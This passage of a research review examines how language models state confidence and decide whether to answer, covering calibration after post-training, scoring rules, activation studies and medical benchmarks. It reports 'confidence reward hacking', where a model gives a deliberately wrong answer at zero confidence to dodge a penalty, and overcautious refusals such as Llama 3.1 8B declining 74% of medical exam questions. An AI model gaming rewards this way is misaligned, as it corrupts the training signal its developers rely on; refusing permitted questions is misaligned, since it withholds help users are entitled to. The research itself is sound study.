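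Later work gives some support to the warning. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that models were overconfident after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Adjusting the temperature removed only part of the error.

A model's calibration depends on the kind of post-training it receives. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated, while a third version, further trained with DPO, was clearly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, because imitation training still uses log loss and DPO does not. GPT-4 had shown a similar contrast in 2023. In histograms that Kalai and colleagues reprint, it was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated afterwards. *Unlocking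 the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes drift towards overconfidence as common, and *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes that confidence can shift even when performance improves.

Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers removes the pressure towards calibration. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the model's confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and asked it to state its confidence. They trained a second copy with a Brier penalty added to the reward, and tested both versions on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

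| Version | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Brier penalty added | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The figures in the middle row almost exactly match those of a model that states 100% confidence in every answer. Such a model would have an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE equal to its error rate, and the error rate in this row was 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the new tasks. The stated confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model got more answers right.

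### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the benchmarks developers use to compare models. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, so guessing beats "I don't know" whenever *p* is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

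Their remedy is to announce a penalty for errors. With a threshold *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and the average score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

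In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested such rules on four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The test was SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions. The prompt stated the scoring rule in an equivalent form that rewards abstaining and creates the same incentives. The models abstained more as the effective penalty for errors rose, but not enough. At effective penalties of three and nine points per error, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

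That is good evidence of overconfidence on obscure facts. The evidence that benchmark scoring causes it is less direct, because the study didn't involve training models under different grading rules. The argument relies on companies selecting models by their scores, which could favor models that guess. In the paper's SimpleQA comparison, o4-mini answered nearly everything and got over three quarters wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on ordinary accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

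### Rewards for calibration

If the reward is the problem, developers can change it. The Brier penalty in the table above cut the ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. Developers need to design the reward carefully, though, because a proper scoring rule on its own can reward wrong answers.

Suppose a model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 60% confidence, its expected Brier penalty is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. If it instead gives an answer that is certainly wrong and states 0% confidence, the penalty is zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this way of avoiding the penalty "confidence reward hacking" in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, and report that it occurs on practical datasets.

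Damani and colleagues solve this problem for the Brier score by adding one point for a right answer. If a model states its true chance *p* of being right, its expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so the answer most likely to be right always has the highest expected reward. The same bonus is not enough with log loss, whose penalty for a confident error has no limit. In the 60% example, the expected reward is 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, which is lower than the zero for a deliberate error. Tan and colleagues also prove that averaging the penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues over many thresholds gives rewards that encourage both accuracy and calibration.

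Such training shows that an assistant can be well calibrated if its developers aim for it, but it may be less well calibrated on tasks outside its training. On the six new question sets, the ECE with the Brier penalty was 0.21, half that of the base model but seven times the figure on HotpotQA. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains a maths model to state its confidence before and after reasoning, also improved calibration on science and trivia questions, though some miscalibration remained.

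Post-training can also change when confidence is informative. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter assistant on the same maths problems, each with a different method. They tested whether the concentration of first-token probabilities, measured before any reasoning, predicted success. The average AUROC over four maths tests was 0.594 for the original assistant. It fell to 0.526 after training to imitate a stronger model's solutions, and rose to 0.644 after distillation, in which the stronger model guides each token of the assistant's own attempts. After reinforcement learning it was 0.320, below the chance level of 0.5, so that version was generally more confident about the problems it failed.

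The same version's confidence was the most useful once it had finished reasoning. When the researchers sampled many solutions and took a majority vote among only the most confident tenth, its accuracy rose from 57.4% to 62.8%. The same filter lowered the accuracy of the other two new versions by about five points each. The 0.320 should be read cautiously, since the first token of a solution may reflect phrasing more than the answer. Still, these results suggest that a finding about confidence at one point in a reply does not necessarily hold at another point, or for a differently trained version of the same model.

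### How much the 2022 paper supports

The 2022 paper supports a narrower claim than the theory Avnat and colleagues cite it for. It shows that base models' internal probabilities contain a good deal of information about which answers are right, and that researchers can extract this information with lettered options, worked examples or extra training. It also states that models after human-feedback training "will not be so well-calibrated" and that models have trouble calibrating P(IK) on new tasks.

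Kadavath and colleagues also did not record how often a model declined to answer. They briefly tried training models to state a percentage, but early experiments showed no major gains on new tasks, so they used the extra output instead. They did not rank medical disciplines by confidence and accuracy. Their findings therefore gave no good reason to expect answer rate to correlate with accuracy in GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, and the lack of such a correlation does not contradict them.

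## What produces a model's stated confidence

When an assistant is asked how sure it is and answers "95%", it may be imitating people, who often write "95% sure" after a definite answer. It may instead be basing the number on an internal estimate of whether its answer is right. Poor calibration could therefore come from imitation, a bad estimate, or a good estimate reported badly, and an imitated number is no evidence of how well the model can judge its answers.

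In open models, researchers can investigate what produces stated confidence by reading and changing activations, the numbers a model computes for each token as it processes text. The model computes them in a series of layers, and Google's Gemma 3 27B has 62. Each layer updates the activations from the layer before it and can bring in information from earlier tokens, but never from later ones.

### When the model computes it

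In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used that restriction to find out when a model computes its confidence. In their main experiments, Gemma saw a trivia question, the answer it had given earlier, a line break, and then a request to rate the answer in one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". If the model works out its confidence only on request, the activations at the line break can't contain it, because the request comes later in the text. If it does so while processing the answer, those activations may already contain the result.

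They first tried steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the model's activations. To get the pattern, they subtracted the average activations for 25 answers rated "No chance" from the average for 25 rated "Almost certain". Adding it at the line break raised Gemma's rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. The effect at the line break was largest in layers 21–25, while at the last token of the prompt, just before the rating, it was largest in layers 30–35. Steering one token after the line break had no effect.

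Activations at the line break can move the rating, but the model might not normally use them. To test whether it does, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, which lowered high ratings to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at the line break alone. At layer 25, this recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none.

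They also moved line-break activations from one question to another. When a high-confidence answer received activations from a low-confidence one, its confidence rating fell, even though the question and answer had not changed. Activations from another high-confidence answer had no comparable effect. This suggests that the line-break activations hold more than the content of the answer.

In a last experiment, Kumaran and colleagues blocked the flow of information between tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the final token's access to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking its access to the line break changed about 21%. The model therefore seems to retrieve a stored value rather than re-examine the answer. But blocking the same link had no effect with the original prompt. The researchers think the information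 can travel through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between in that case. They call retrieval the dominant route but not the only one.

The pattern was broadly the same for Gemma on maths and MMLU questions, for Qwen 2.5 7B, and for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. But erasing the information at the line break made no difference in Magistral, apparently because the written reasoning already contained much of it.

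### What the number reflects

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the stored value is just a copy of token probability. They computed six summaries of the token probabilities in each answer, such as the average and the lowest. Together these explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings, and the line-break activations explained a further 38%. The model computes the probabilities of the answer's first token from the activations just before the answer, and changing those activations did not affect the rating. The researchers conclude that stated confidence reflects a separate and richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

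A richer evaluation isn't necessarily more accurate. Gemma's ratings separated right from wrong answers slightly less well than the average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. The further 38% is variance in the rating, and some of it may be bias. Kumaran and colleagues mention earlier evidence that a model becomes more confident in an answer just by having chosen it.

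*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a follow-up by the lead author, makes bias look more likely. Kumaran tested four assistants without reasoning on two multiple-choice sets. Token probabilities predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer than whether the answer was right. After Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that it shared with token probabilities, the remainder predicted correctness at close to chance.

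### Components that inflate it

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the source of inflated confidence in two small assistants, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They took conversations in which a model had answered a question wrongly and made a second version of each, changing only the wrong answer to the right one. They measured confidence by comparing the model's scores for high numbers (70 to 99) with its scores for low numbers (0 to 30) just before it stated its confidence as a number. They kept the cases in which the corrected answer sharply lowered confidence and estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed to the drop.

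In each network, cutting 3,000 connections, under 0.6% of the total, removed 74–79% of the preference for high numbers. In Qwen, nearly all the components that contributed most to this preference were in the last third of the layers, and eight of the top ten were the same on all three question sets. Most were MLP blocks, which process each token separately. In Llama, two attention heads, which move information between tokens, also mattered.

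These components are largely insensitive to whether an answer is true. Asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen answered "architect". Zhao and colleagues replaced this with the right answer ("politician"), a synonym ("political leader"), a plausible error ("priest") and an irrelevant phrase ("board game"). Averaged over many questions, each kind of replacement lowered the confidence measure by between 7.7 and 8.7 points. The components apparently raise confidence in whatever the model itself has answered.

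This result depends on which cases Zhao and colleagues selected. They had set aside the cases in which the right answer raised confidence. When they traced those separately, the top components included none of the original ten. So the model's confidence does respond to correctness in some cases, through other parts of the network. The researchers accept that they have found a cause of inflated confidence, not the whole system that estimates confidence.

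To reduce the inflation, they steered the top ten components away from high confidence while the model rated its answer. The table shows the results at the best steering strength they tried. PopQA and NQOpen are sets of short factual questions.

| Question set | Qwen2.5-3B, ECE before → after | Llama-3.2-3B, ECE before → after |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.49 → 0.11 | 0.57 → 0.02 |
| NQOpen | 0.55 → 0.10 | 0.51 → 0.09 |
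| MMLU | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.17 → 0.07 |

Steering also cut the ECE of the larger Qwen2.5-7B on PopQA from 0.65 to 0.07. These are large improvements in the level of confidence, but they were fairly easy to get on PopQA because an overconfident model with an ECE of 0.57 can be right at most 43% of the time, so lowering almost every number would help. Platt scaling, a standard correction that remaps the stated numbers using questions with known answers, brought Llama's ECE on PopQA down to 0.008. It can't improve the AUROC, because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. So the fall in ECE from steering doesn't show that a user could pick out the wrong answers any better.

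### A usable signal behind a poor number

If some components inflate the stated confidence, a better estimate might exist elsewhere in the model. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, searched for such an estimate in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a probe, a simple formula applied to activations, to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual success rate. A second probe could predict the model's stated confidence, but it used an almost unrelated pattern of activations.

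Miao and Ungar then used the first probe to decide how far to steer the stated confidence up or down on each question. On a maths test, the ECE fell from 0.36 to 0.11 in Qwen, from 0.35 to 0.03 in Mistral and from 0.15 to 0.04 in Llama. They describe the original problem as a "readout failure" rather than a lack of knowledge.

That claim may be too strong. Like P(IK), the probe needed training on questions with known answers. A model may also contain information that it doesn't use. For example, Kumaran and colleagues could predict correctness from activations even at tokens where steering had no effect on the rating.

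A probe may also improve only the level of confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that a model trained to forecast events was right 70% of the time when it stated 93% confidence. A probe had about half the ECE of the stated confidence (0.044 against 0.093), but it separated right from wrong answers no better (AUROC 0.756 against 0.758).

Even a good estimate loses detail when the model turns it into a number. Dai and Wang found that models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values on a scale from 0 to 100. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the answers still clustered near the top. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small assistants, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

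A model's stated confidence also depends on how it is requested. In Dai and Wang's tests, a scale from 0 to 20 gave every model a better ratio of meta-d′ to task performance than the usual 0 to 100. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the ratio rose from 0.74 to 0.79. Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma rate its confidence as it answered and again when shown the answers afterwards, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.63.

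Miao and Ungar found a sharper contrast. When a model only rated its chance of solving a problem, the activation patterns for high confidence and high accuracy partly agreed, with a similarity of up to 0.26 on a scale from −1 to 1. When it rated its chance and solved the problem in one reply, the patterns pointed in opposite directions, with a similarity as low as −0.63. Medical researchers differ in whether they ask for confidence with the answer or afterwards, and that alone may make their results differ.

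Inaccurate stated confidence is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks self-knowledge. Even if a study finds no link between the stated number and accuracy, the same model's token probabilities may still separate right from wrong answers, a possibility that Bentegeac and colleagues tested on medical questions. This doesn't help someone using a chat window, who can usually get only the stated number. The evidence from activations comes from open models far smaller than the leading assistants, so bad estimates and bad reporting of those estimates may contribute to the errors in different proportions in the larger models.

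### Whether there is a degree of belief to report

Some philosophers doubt that a model has any degree of confidence to report. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask whether models have credences, which are mental states also called degrees of belief. They argue that researchers who speak of a model's confidence generally mean it literally. For example, Kadavath and colleagues wanted systems that faithfully evaluate their own level of confidence, not just produce calibrated numbers.

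Keeling and Street consider it plausible that models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. They set aside a model's reports of its own credences, because a model trained on human writing would produce such reports whether or not it had credences. Probes can use a model's activations to detect whether a statement is true, but the states they detect need not be beliefs, since desires that happened to correlate with the truth would give the same result.

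They also argue that the usual measures might miss credences even if models have them:

- The software picks a stated number partly at random, so the model could have stated a different one.
- Sampling consistency depends on settings such as temperature, which the researcher chooses. Keeling and Street accept that the settings used in training would avoid this distortion, but they see no established reason why the spread of answers should then match a credence.
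- Token probabilities belong to words, while credences belong to claims. One could add up the probabilities of "Yes", "sure" and other ways of agreeing, but it is unclear what to do with a further 12% on "probably", and rewording the question changes all the figures.

Keeling and Street wanted a mechanism connecting an internal state to the model's reported confidence, and the 2026 experiments supply part of one. Kumaran and colleagues found a state that influences the report when researchers change it. This does not establish that the state is a credence. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The experiments are evidence of use. Coherence is more doubtful, since *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research in which models' reported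 credences broke basic rules of probability.

Researchers can also leave the question open and test whether assuming a degree of belief helps predict what a model does. Smolin and Wilder (2026) did this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, using patients who might have chronic kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players must work out who has a hidden role), and the results of social science experiments. They asked each model about each case in 16 ways. Some prompts asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet at given odds. They then inferred a single number for each case from some of the replies and used it to predict the others.

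A single inferred number can predict a model's replies only if those replies have something in common. For highly capable models, predictions from such a number put pairs of replies in the right order roughly 80–95% of the time, but they did much worse for weaker models. Stated probabilities were relatively good measures of the inferred number, especially in the most capable models.

This supports treating a capable model's stated confidence as a guide to how the model will act. It doesn't show that the model is right, because a model that consistently overestimated the risk of kidney disease could be just as predictable. Testing whether confidence goes with correct answers requires comparing it with an answer key. The model doesn't need to have degrees of belief for this comparison to work, just as a rain forecast can be calibrated even though the software that produces it has no beliefs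 about the weather.

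## What decides whether a model answers

A model's decision to answer or decline can be split into two stages. The model estimates the chance *p* that its answer is right, then answers if *p* passes a threshold. The estimate depends at least partly on what the model knows, but the threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Developers and users can change the threshold without changing the model's knowledge.

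### The threshold rule

The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose starts from a threshold *t* and sets the cost of an error at *t*/(1 − *t*) points, with one point for a right answer and none for declining. Calling that cost *c* and solving for *t* gives the threshold for any penalty. Answering beats declining when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

For example, if a wrong answer loses one point, the threshold is 50%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits the rule to a 1970 paper by Chow.

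Two models with the same knowledge can therefore have very different answer rates. Suppose both have a 90% chance of being right on each of 40 toxicology questions, 60% on each of another 30 and 30% on each of the last 30, and both estimate these chances perfectly. Each would get 63 right if it had to answer everything, so their domain knowledge is 63%. The table shows the results at different thresholds.

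| Cost of an error | Threshold | Answer rate | Right answers | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 63 | 63% |
| 1 | 50% | 70% | 54 | 77% |
| 3 | 75% | 40% | 36 | 90% |

Comparing fields within one model avoids this problem only if the threshold is the same in every field. Even then, the answer rate can rank the fields wrongly, because it depends on how many questions pass the threshold rather than on the average chance of being right. As an extreme example, suppose a model accurately estimates its chance of being right and answers only when that chance is at least 75%. In anatomy, it has a 70% chance on every question. In toxicology, it has an 80% chance on half the questions and 20% on the rest. The model answers half the toxicology questions and no anatomy questions, even though its domain knowledge is 70% in anatomy and 50% in toxicology.

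### Testing whether confidence drives abstention

Real models may not work in these two stages. They might, for example, decline certain topics out of habit, without estimating anything. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested the two-stage account in four phases. (This study is separate from the work on the line break in Gemma, which Kumaran also led.) They made SimpleQA's short factual questions multiple choice by adding three wrong options to each, and used 1,000 of these questions in the main experiments. One question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010.

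In the first phase, models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the token probability of the chosen option and rescaled it with a temperature, fitted on another 1,000 questions, to improve its calibration. They also showed each model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence using one of ten classes.

The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain. In the prompt, the researchers warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer, although they all had one, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". They then fitted a curve relating each model's abstentions to its token probabilities from the first phase. The fitted threshold in the table is the confidence at which a model abstained half the time. The accuracy when answering comes from the counts of right and wrong answers.

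| Model | Accuracy, forced to answer | Answer rate | Accuracy when answering | Fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 18.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 56.2% | 71.4% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 43.4% | 69.1% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 72.8% | 57.1% | 38% |

Gemma answered most often of the four models but had the least domain knowledge, so anyone who judged them by their willingness to answer would have picked the worst one. DeepSeek, which had the most knowledge, answered least often. Four models are too few to establish a general pattern.

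When a model declined a question, that was only weak evidence that it didn't know the answer. GPT-4o got 637 questions right when it had to answer and 300 when it could abstain. If the option to abstain didn't change the answers it did give, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined, compared with 69% of those it answered. For DeepSeek, the figures are about 66% and 77%.

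Confidence predicted which questions a model declined. In GPT-4o, it had about ten times the effect of question difficulty, the ease of finding relevant text on Wikipedia, or any feature of the question's wording and topic. However, the curve based on confidence alone fitted only modestly (a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 1 is a perfect fit), and the change from abstaining to answering was gradual. Raising confidence by ten percentage points made GPT-4o about 12 points less likely to abstain.

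Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. This was reasonable, since so few abstentions leave little to explain, but it means the findings apply to models that abstain more often. A model that almost never abstains may not be applying any threshold to its confidence.

### Changing the confidence and changing the threshold

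In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma towards high or low confidence on 500 questions to test whether confidence affects abstention or is only correlated with it. They built the steering pattern from 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, half with high confidence and half with low, so that the pattern wouldn't just reflect the difference between right and wrong answers.

Steering Gemma's confidence changed how often it answered without adding any knowledge to the model. Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the low-confidence steering and fell only to 53.7% with the high-confidence steering.

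Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. The 67% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because they defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and that of abstaining, so the steering pattern may partly contain a preference for or against abstaining. The experiment shows convincingly that an internal state controls the answer rate, but it is weaker evidence that this state is an estimate of being right.

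The fourth phase left the activations unchanged and instructed the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but they did not apply it exactly. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it already abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Moon points out that it abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. Even a blind guess on a four-option question is right 25% of the time, so at 10% it should have answered every question.

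With the original prompt, Gemma abstained on under 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's sensitivity to the instructed threshold therefore partly results from this choice of prompt.

Stated confidence also predicted abstention after the researchers accounted for token probability, in all four models and both with and without an instructed threshold. But it predicted correctness less well than token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 compared with 0.63 to 0.75. The researchers take this as evidence that models evaluate their answers in a second way when deciding whether to give them. For users, this means that a signal only slightly better than chance at detecting errors influences which questions get answered.

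Something besides measured confidence also influences whether a model answers. Gemma's activations just before its first-phase answer predicted later abstentions well beyond what the two confidence measures could explain, with an AUROC of 0.77. Hidden knowledge of correctness was apparently not the reason, since the information about correctness that the confidence measures missed predicted abstention no better than chance. The researchers could not identify what other information in the activations predicted abstention. They tested only direct answers, so models that reason first may decide differently.

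### Whether models follow a stated scoring rule

The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the stated penalty for an error rose, but less than the threshold rule requires. Moon ran a more detailed test on 12 versions of smaller open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of post-training. Under the scoring described in the prompt, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one earned nothing and abstaining earned *t* points, so a model should answer only if *p* is above *t*.

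With *t* at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, though the rate had little room to rise from 93%. Without the line, the rate had plenty of room to rise, but the same change in *t* lowered it by 5.5 points.

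Models were also inconsistent on individual questions. A model that follows the rule and doesn't change its estimates would never decline a question at a low threshold and then answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, the average model did this on 13.5% of questions, and the worst did so on 40%.

These failures might come from bad estimates of *p*, so Moon gave the models a candidate answer along with its probability of being right, and asked whether to give that answer or abstain. On a measure where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the 12 models averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better, at 0.46 and 0.31. But on ordinary questions, with the extra line in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention rates by only about three percentage points.

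Training did not reliably fix the problem. Moon trained one 7-billion-parameter model to abstain according to the stated threshold, but the model learned to do so under one particular wording of the prompt. With that wording, it answered about 1% of questions at a threshold of 0.75. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised this to over 93%.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, found a similar weakness in a commercial model, GPT-5 mini, on questions from PopQA. When the model declined to answer, they asked again and required a best guess. This let them count the right and wrong answers it had withheld, which most abstention studies don't do.

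The prompts gave one point for a right answer, took away one for a wrong answer, and gave 0.4 for abstaining. If a wrong answer loses *c* points and abstaining earns *g*, the confidence threshold for answering is (*c* + *g*)/(1 + *c*), which is 70% here. Raising the penalty to 100 points should raise the threshold above 99%. But GPT-5 mini withheld 48% of its wrong answers with the one-point penalty and 47% with the 100-point penalty.

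GPT-5 mini reacted more to the reward for abstaining. When that reward rose from 0.4 to 40 points, it withheld 78% of its wrong answers but still gave 68% of its right ones. A right answer still earned only one point, so a model maximising its score would have abstained every time.

Other parts of the prompt also had large effects on how often the same model answered the same questions:

| Prompt for GPT-5 mini | Answer rate |
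|---|---|
| Question only | 97% |
| Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% |
| Payoffs, stated confidence and principles | 56% |
| Same, without the payoffs | 76% |
| Same, without stating confidence | 25% |

The principles were short norms such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. Allowing Llama-3-8B to say "I don't know" had an even stronger effect, reducing the share of questions it answered from 96% to 0.2%.

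Under a fixed prompt, a model is still more likely to be right on the questions it answers than on those it declines. Zong and colleagues found that, with the full prompt, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its wrong answers and gave 81% of its right ones. The answer rate itself depends mostly on the prompt, so comparing it between studies that worded their prompts differently reveals little about what the models know.

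A researcher can also decide for the model, by collecting an answer to every question and discarding those with low confidence. At the same answer rate, discarding the answers with the lowest stated confidence separated right from wrong slightly better than the model's own abstentions did for GPT-5 mini, but worse for the two other models in the main comparison. Moon's version used P(True), corrected with known answers. Its answer rate fell, as the rule requires, from 46% at a threshold of 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. But the method could do worse than the models' own abstentions when the correction came from a different set of questions.

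### Separating knowledge from willingness

Published results can sometimes show whether a model scores well because it knows more or because it guesses more. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports enough to estimate how much a model knows and how often it guesses. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including health and law (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The models had no search tools, and the prompt told them that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer.

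Accuracy *a* is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, with declined questions counting as not correct. The hallucination rate *h* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, whether it answered or declined them. Since the model fails to get a share 1 − *a* right, its wrong answers make up *h*(1 − *a*) of all questions. Adding the right answers gives

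answer rate ≈ *a* + *h*(1 − *a*)

The result is slightly too low because it leaves out answers graded as partly correct. The benchmark also reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Readers can use it to calculate *a* or *h* when they know only the other.

| Model | Version | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Answer rate | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
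| Grok 4 | 2025 | 39% | 64% | 78% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 81% | 88% | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | 26% | 38% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 69% | 90% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 11% | 63% | 93% |

In 2025, GPT-5 attempted about ten percentage points more of the questions than Grok 4 but had the same accuracy. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined most questions, yet fewer than half of the answers it gave were right. Its limited knowledge partly justified its caution, but it was not cautious enough to make its answers reliable. Jackson and colleagues report that the lowest attempt rate of any model was 42%, presumably Haiku's. The formula gives 38%, and partly correct answers would explain the difference.

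The net score subtracts one point for each error, so by the threshold rule a model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so the other 33 would have done at least as well by declining every question.

The current leaders do far better, although the questions have changed. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out the questions that had become too easy. On this version, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy but a net score of 46. Fable's hallucination rate and Carbon's accuracy in the table are calculated from these scores.

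Fable answers about 90% of questions and gets 22% of all questions wrong, while Carbon answers about 63% and gets under 5% wrong. These figures don't show which model knows more, because accuracy doesn't count correct answers that a model could have given but withheld. Carbon would match Fable's 68% accuracy if it had to answer the questions it declined and got about a quarter of them right. Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%, but its net score is outside the top three, which implies that it answers at most about half the questions.

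In 2025 Grok 4 had the best net score in health, one of the six domains, although Claude 4.1 Opus led overall. The firm compares domains by net score, and a good score in health could come from knowing more medicine or from declining more of the hard questions. Telling which would require separate counts of right, wrong and declined answers in health.

### Refusals and the wording of the options

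The threshold rule does not cover policy refusals, which can make up most of a model's responses on a medical test. In *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (2025), Moëll, Farestam and Beskow gave models 535 multiple-choice questions adapted from Swedish clinical exams for doctors. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, declined to answer 74% of them and told the user to see a medical professional.

Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.4%, well below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 41.7%, and the larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 71.4%. Llama 3.1 8B's developers had probably made it quicker to refuse medical questions, and the benchmark counted every refusal as an error. The model is unlikely to have lost most of its predecessor's medical knowledge. The score also understates its knowledge because Moëll and colleagues rejected any answer that was not in exactly the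 required format.

A low abstention rate can be just as misleading if the test offers no clear way to abstain. Song, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting large language models with clinical knowledge graph*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions about intravenous fluids before, during and after surgery. Adding a "Don't Know" option to multiple-choice questions raised the rate at which models admitted uncertainty from 2.68% to 20.01%. These percentages apparently cover only the responses that were not correct, so the overall abstention rate would be lower. Even with the option, models that didn't give the right answer usually gave a wrong one instead of admitting uncertainty.

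Song and colleagues wrote another 262 questions based on the records of surgical patients. Claude did worse than the other two models on these, but not on the questions about general knowledge of fluid therapy. Of its incorrect responses, 73% opened with a statement that it "cannot and should not function as a medical expert" for actual patients. The patient descriptions had apparently triggered a policy refusal.

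## Answer rate and accuracy across medical disciplines

Avnat and colleagues tested whether a model's willingness to answer reflects its knowledge across medical disciplines. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could answer each question or choose "I do not know". For each discipline, the researchers compared how often the models answered with how often those answers were right.

The questions came from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts that the company Kahun Medical built from more than 50,000 publications. Kahun employs 11 of the paper's 15 authors. A typical link connects a disease to a symptom and records how often they occur together. The researchers generated 105,222 multiple-choice questions by writing a template for each kind of link and filling it in from the graph.

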